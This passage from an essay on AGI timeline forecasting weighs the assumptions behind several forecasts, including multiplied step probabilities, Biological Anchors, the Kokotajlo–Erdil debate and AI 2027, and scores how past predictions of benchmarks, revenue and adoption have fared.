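| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a valid way to find the chance that they all succeed, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they followed this rule, and they adjusted their figures for some steps accordingly. They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." If each of ten steps had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 35%.

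The danger lies in how hard it is to imagine the earlier successes fully. Take five technical steps that all depend on whether AI can automate research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 55% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 5%. The true chance that all five succeed is

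0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 30%,

about six times as high. A forecaster using conditional probabilities correctly would give the steps 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%, because each success makes it more likely that AI can automate research. The figures in the paper don't rise like this. After assuming that someone has invented AGI algorithms and made them learn faster than people, it gives cheap operation a 16% chance and sufficient chips and power 46%.

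Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years, and doubt that AI will speed this up much. Semiconductor physics may well limit AI researchers as much as human ones, but it only limits the efficiency of each operation. A better algorithm could need fewer operations, and they say they are very uncertain how many are needed. Their doubt about AI-driven research also affects several of the factors they multiply together, so if it is wrong, the errors compound in the product.

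Another objection is that if the technical steps succeeded early, a war or pandemic would have less time to interfere. The paper gives war a 30% chance of derailing AGI by 2043. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 1.8% a year, or 12% by 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that AGI itself makes war more likely, so the danger is concentrated around its arrival. That is plausible for war but less so for depressions.

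They also considered whether they had missed other routes to AGI, and concluded that their steps were general enough to cover them. This is mostly fair for their definition of AGI, but AGI that does only cognitive work doesn't need robots, which raises the chance to about 0.7%. An expensive early AGI could also help design the cheaper chips and robots that the paper treats as separate steps.

Raising the probability of each of the five technical steps to 80% while leaving the other five unchanged gives a combined probability of 12%, which is within the judges' range. The forecast therefore depends much more on overall optimism or pessimism about technology than its ten separate estimates suggest. The paper also describes transformative AGI as rather likely by 2100, so its estimate does not imply that AGI is centuries away.

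### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The November 2026 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil shows how much one shared assumption can matter. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both figures are chances of an *intelligence explosion*, meaning very rapid AI-driven progress.

In Patel's transcript, Erdil attributes most of the gap to the software-only singularity, which he describes as something like ten years of progress in six months with the same compute. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate.

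Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could happen in 2028 or 2029 instead. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot. Limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly, and AI systems would learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

Neither man gave a probability for every step, but an illustration shows how a single disagreement could produce both totals:

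| Step | Figures close to Kokotajlo's view | The same with Erdil's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is fully automated before 2029 | 75% | 75% |
| Progress then accelerates enormously on the same compute | 80% | 30% |
| The resulting AI surpasses experts in every field before 2029 | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 54% | 20% |

Erdil may also doubt that automation will come so soon, in which case the middle figure could be higher than 30%. Settling the middle step would take evidence on whether better research judgment can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

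Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation depends on a different assumption, namely how fast AI advances if there is no early explosion. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would certainly lead to full automation by 2040. To reach 50% overall, the remaining 80% of cases must then have a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040:

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50.

That figure reflects expectations about compute, data and especially robots, since full automation includes physical work. If Kokotajlo differed from Erdil only on the explosion, his probability for full automation by 2040 would be 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.375, or 71%, which is 21 percentage points above Erdil's.

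A small difference in the two debaters' probabilities can produce a large gap between their medians. Raising the chance of an early explosion from 49% to 51% moves the median for expert-level AI from after 2028 to 2028 or earlier, possibly a shift of many years. They were therefore right to agree that their probabilities were not hugely different, even though their headline dates are more than a decade apart. For comparing forecasts, the probability of AGI by a fixed year is steadier than the median.

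Erdil's dates have moved as well. Patel's 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu opened with a segment called "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would put AGI around 2055. His median is now 2040 for a milestone that is at least as hard.

### Three cruxes

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues groups the disagreements among forecasters into three questions: whether current approaches can scale to AGI (capability), how fast abilities then grow (takeoff), and how fast society changes (diffusion). A person's answers largely determine which kind of forecaster they are.

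In the worked example, *p* represents the capability crux and the adoption delay represents diffusion. Takeoff has no number of its own, but it affects both. Automated researchers could make current methods succeed sooner, find a missing idea faster, and help firms adopt the result. Someone who gives a 54% chance to an explosion that produces AGI before 2029 has a median before 2029 whatever they think of current methods, as long as automated researchers could find any missing idea in time. This is why Kokotajlo can accept that today's AI learns inefficiently and still expect superintelligence in 2027. For someone who rejects a fast takeoff, the date depends heavily on both of the other answers.

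Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and argue that agreement among independent methods strengthens the evidence. But these methods aren't fully independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modelers all see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. Counting them as three separate confirmations makes the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of steps that share a cause as if they were independent, except that here the error favors early dates.

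They also name two observations that should make people reconsider assumptions behind late dates: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. How much either should change a forecast depends on how likely it would be if current methods are enough for AGI, and how likely if they aren't. Suppose the probability that AI completes such projects by the end of 2027 is 80% in the first case and 50% in the second. Success would then raise *p* from 50% to 62%, while failure would lower it to 29%. Success is weaker evidence than failure here because AI could automate coding even if current methods aren't enough for AGI.

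## How forecasts resting on each assumption have fared

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. But the assumptions behind these forecasts imply smaller predictions about spending, test scores, revenue and jobs, many of which have already come true or failed.

### Biological Anchors

In the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra assumed that AI would improve as developers used more compute. Her 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, usually called *Biological Anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

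Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into "training" the brain. The question has no single answer, so Cotra used six, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists with the weight given to each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
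|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, which learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
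| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

"Feedback" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which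 Cotra rounded to 2050.

### The parameter that moved the date

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with data that Epoch AI has collected since. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the data center boom. Her report left out the growing length of training runs, but its larger error was about algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200%, and effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

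Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for something that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra did warn in the report that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other major one.

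Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is about 11.5 powers of ten more. In a simplified calculation, the number of years needed to close that gap is 11.5 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which training compute grows each year.

| Assumption about growth | Growth in effective compute per year | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
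| As Cotra forecast | 3.6-fold | About 2041 |
| With the AlexNet study's own rate for algorithms | 4.7-fold | About 2038 |
| With the actual rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | About 2033 |
| With all the actual rates | 10.7-fold | About 2032 |

Cotra's median was later than 2041 because spending in the full model eventually reaches its cap and some anchors require far more compute. Still, correcting one growth rate moves the date by eight years, while a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves it by less than two. Much of the criticism nevertheless focused on the stranger anchors.

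Astral Codex Ten reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model gave AGI in 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. This overstates the effect of the growth data alone. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, apparently the recalculation in question, the new growth rates move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also requires assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure the post concedes is hard to ground in evidence. Measured data therefore account for only a little over half of the correction, and nobody will know for years whether the corrected date is right.

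A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that a different growth rate would not have changed the conclusion, because social pressure would have led Cotra to adjust something else to keep the date respectable. Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, and none of the main reasons was simply faster algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, replied to the commenter that hardly any other research on algorithmic progress was available in 2020. Both points are fair, and the suspicion is almost impossible to test.

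Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research made the more useful criticism that Cotra had treated the key growth rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. If the model had allowed for algorithms improving anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, it would have given much more than an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, even with the same median.

### Forecasts of test scores since 2025

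In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some made for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Todd had joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with answers a computer can check | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
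| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

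On FrontierMath, AI reached roughly the level Todd expected for 2030 more than three years early. Todd attributes much of the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether AI would stay on its faster recent trend or return to the older one. Todd's forecasts often fell between the two trends, but AI stayed on the faster one.

Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. They follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point rise and expects another two will forecast far too low a score in the middle of the curve.

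Todd estimates that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong for 2025. The junior AI professionals whose forecasts Epoch AI scored predicted a median score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of AI research tasks. Their one big miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks when forecasting 2025. People who followed AI closely could therefore predict a year of progress fairly well. The largest underestimates Todd lists are forecasts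 for the end of 2026 by a panel with more varied backgrounds.

The results still favor the assumption that growth continues. Forecasters who extended the recent trend did better than those who expected a return to the slower one, although neither group had to predict what happens when inputs run short.

### AI 2027

The "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, rests on a more aggressive version of the same assumption. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and its many specific predictions for the months before that can be used to test the assumption.

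*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) grades the AI 2027 scenario by *pace*. If AI took 12 months to make the progress that the scenario expected in nine, the pace would be 75%. It puts the pace of the measurable predictions at about 65% and finds most of the others on schedule. At 65%, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in compute and staff slowed.

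By August the estimate had risen to 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise may not reflect faster progress, because the August grading dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The averaging method also affects the estimate. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category would already have given 75%.

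*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists several misses:

- The survey used to track how much the public thinks about AI showed no increase. This was the largest error, though Lifland and colleagues think they may have chosen a poor measure.
- There was no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as the scenario expected by mid-2026.
- Leading AI companies were less secure than predicted. Lifland and colleagues doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were secure even against their own AI agents.
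- AI was speeding up research less than predicted, partly because the group had overestimated how much it helped at the start of the scenario.

The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue that month was around $65 billion. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, by November AI was also accelerating research more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

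A pace of 70–90% is impressive for a scenario many readers dismissed as science fiction, but its authors chose both the measures and the grading method. The scenario does much worse on practical work. Naam calculates that its time horizons at 80% success were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. That gap is almost seven doublings, or about two years of growth at the recent rate.

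The scenario was also faster than some of its authors' own forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. Lifland had added time for possible mistakes in the model, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later the group moved its dates sharply forward, so it is unclear whether the extra caution was right.

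Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. It rates the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

### Predictions about missing abilities

Forecasts that AI would need a breakthrough have a worse record, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

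The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did only slightly better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

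Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known and having new insights. Many skeptics make the same assumption about science in general. The assumption was wrong for mathematics, at least for problems that people had already stated precisely.

Cotra made a similar mistake about games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades Cotra's prediction that by the end of the year AI would not play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 completed one Pokémon game after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable completed another in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from how long a child would take. The result is weaker evidence about AI's ability to learn, because the internet has many guides to Pokémon. A game nobody has written about would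 be a harder test.

In criticizing *Biological Anchors*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was apparently right that Cotra's date for AGI was too late, but wrong about what would make it come sooner. He expected some paradigm shift to make the report's compute calculations irrelevant. He also argued that AGI would probably come before 2050 in any case, because if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would find something better in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift had occurred by 2026, and doesn't count reasoning models as one.

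This record is somewhat unfair to skeptics. A prediction that AI can't do something fails as soon as AI does it, but it can be scored as correct only if it has a deadline. Most people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm haven't set one. Failures therefore accumulate, while doubts that have been correct so far, such as those about learning on the job, remain open. The scored predictions show that people are poor at identifying which abilities today's methods can't supply, but not that today's methods can supply them all.

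### Predictions about adoption

Forecasters have underestimated how much people would pay for AI. By July, the superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was already too low. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were also much too low for revenue but too high for benchmarks, the reverse of the common view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use. However, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 now looks too high, since OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the fall.

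Predictions of rapid change at work have mostly been too early. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Some programmers came to rely on agents in 2025, but at the end of that year people were using AI for only about 6% of work tasks, mostly as an assistant.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but in October Amodei said that it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Slow diffusion would produce this kind of error, where a forecast made from inside an AI company is nearly right about that company but much too early for everyone else.

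The oldest of these examples is from 2016, when the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Software has matched specialists at detecting particular conditions, but Hinton treated reading scans as the whole job, and radiologists also deal with unusual cases, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

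Altman's and Amodei's predictions fit Todd's finding that company leaders' dates slip by up to a year. Hinton's prediction doesn't, probably because medicine has far more obstacles to adoption than software does. A single correction for overoptimism therefore won't work for every industry.

Forecasters have been most accurate when they predicted little change. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed, himself included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and national statistics show none. This only slightly supports the assumption that diffusion takes time, because someone who expected AI to transform the economy in 2030 would have predicted the same figures for 2026 as someone who expected it to take until 2060.

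### How much weight the record can bear

Most of the evidence comes from a short and unusual period. Todd's review covers 18 months in which AI progressed quickly and investment soared. The faster trend was still holding in 2026, but that does not show whether growth will slow when companies run short of chips, money or power around 2030. A forecaster who expected a slowdown in 2029 could have got every question about 2026 right.

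Many of the scored questions are also related. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and AI revenue all depend on the same few models from the same few companies. Someone who underestimated how well reinforcement learning would work in 2025 would have been too low on all four, so those misses are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones.

The record also depends on which forecasts are reviewed. People can choose which predictions to count, and they are more likely to publish a review when the results are striking. Annual publications that grade everything they predicted avoid much of this problem. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a mixed record for predictions only a year ahead. These totals don't show whether the wrong forecasts were too early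 or too late, which someone would need to know to correct an AGI date.

Even good forecasts of benchmark scores may be of little use for predicting when AI will do ordinary work well. Models reached 94% on FrontierMath in September, but two months later none could do any of Epoch AI's own tasks to the standard it expects of an employee. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, so forecasters have to keep changing what they predict. They also list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without more of them, nobody can tell whether events that a forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

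Measurement error can make a correct forecast look wrong. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 15 to 40 hours, but soon abandoned that range as too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, which is within the range.

### Always 15 to 25 years away

People often cite the longer record of AI predictions as a reason to ignore AGI forecasts altogether. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Over a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those in predictions that had already failed.

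Twenty years is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that few people will check it. If forecasters choose it for that reason, their dates contain almost no information about AI.

The finding is weaker than people usually claim. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. Armstrong and Sotala worked from published statements, which overrepresent people with something striking to say, and they often had to turn a vague remark into a single year. The people quoted also meant different things by human-level AI. A constant interval isn't always a sign of bad reasoning either, since Laplace's rule also gives a median that recedes with each year of failure.

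Recent forecasts only partly fit the pattern of always predicting arrival in about 20 years. The median forecast was 24 years away both among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026. But survey medians and Metaculus estimates have both moved to earlier dates, whereas under that pattern the predicted date would move one year later every year.

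The AI Futures Project and Demis Hassabis now give dates one to three years away, far outside Armstrong and Sotala's range. Their forecasts could reflect fashion, since people in AI talk to one another and a short date may now be as conventional in some circles as 20 years once was. But these forecasts are much easier to check than most earlier ones. If AI still can't do the work of a top researcher at the end of 2029, the assumptions behind them will have failed.
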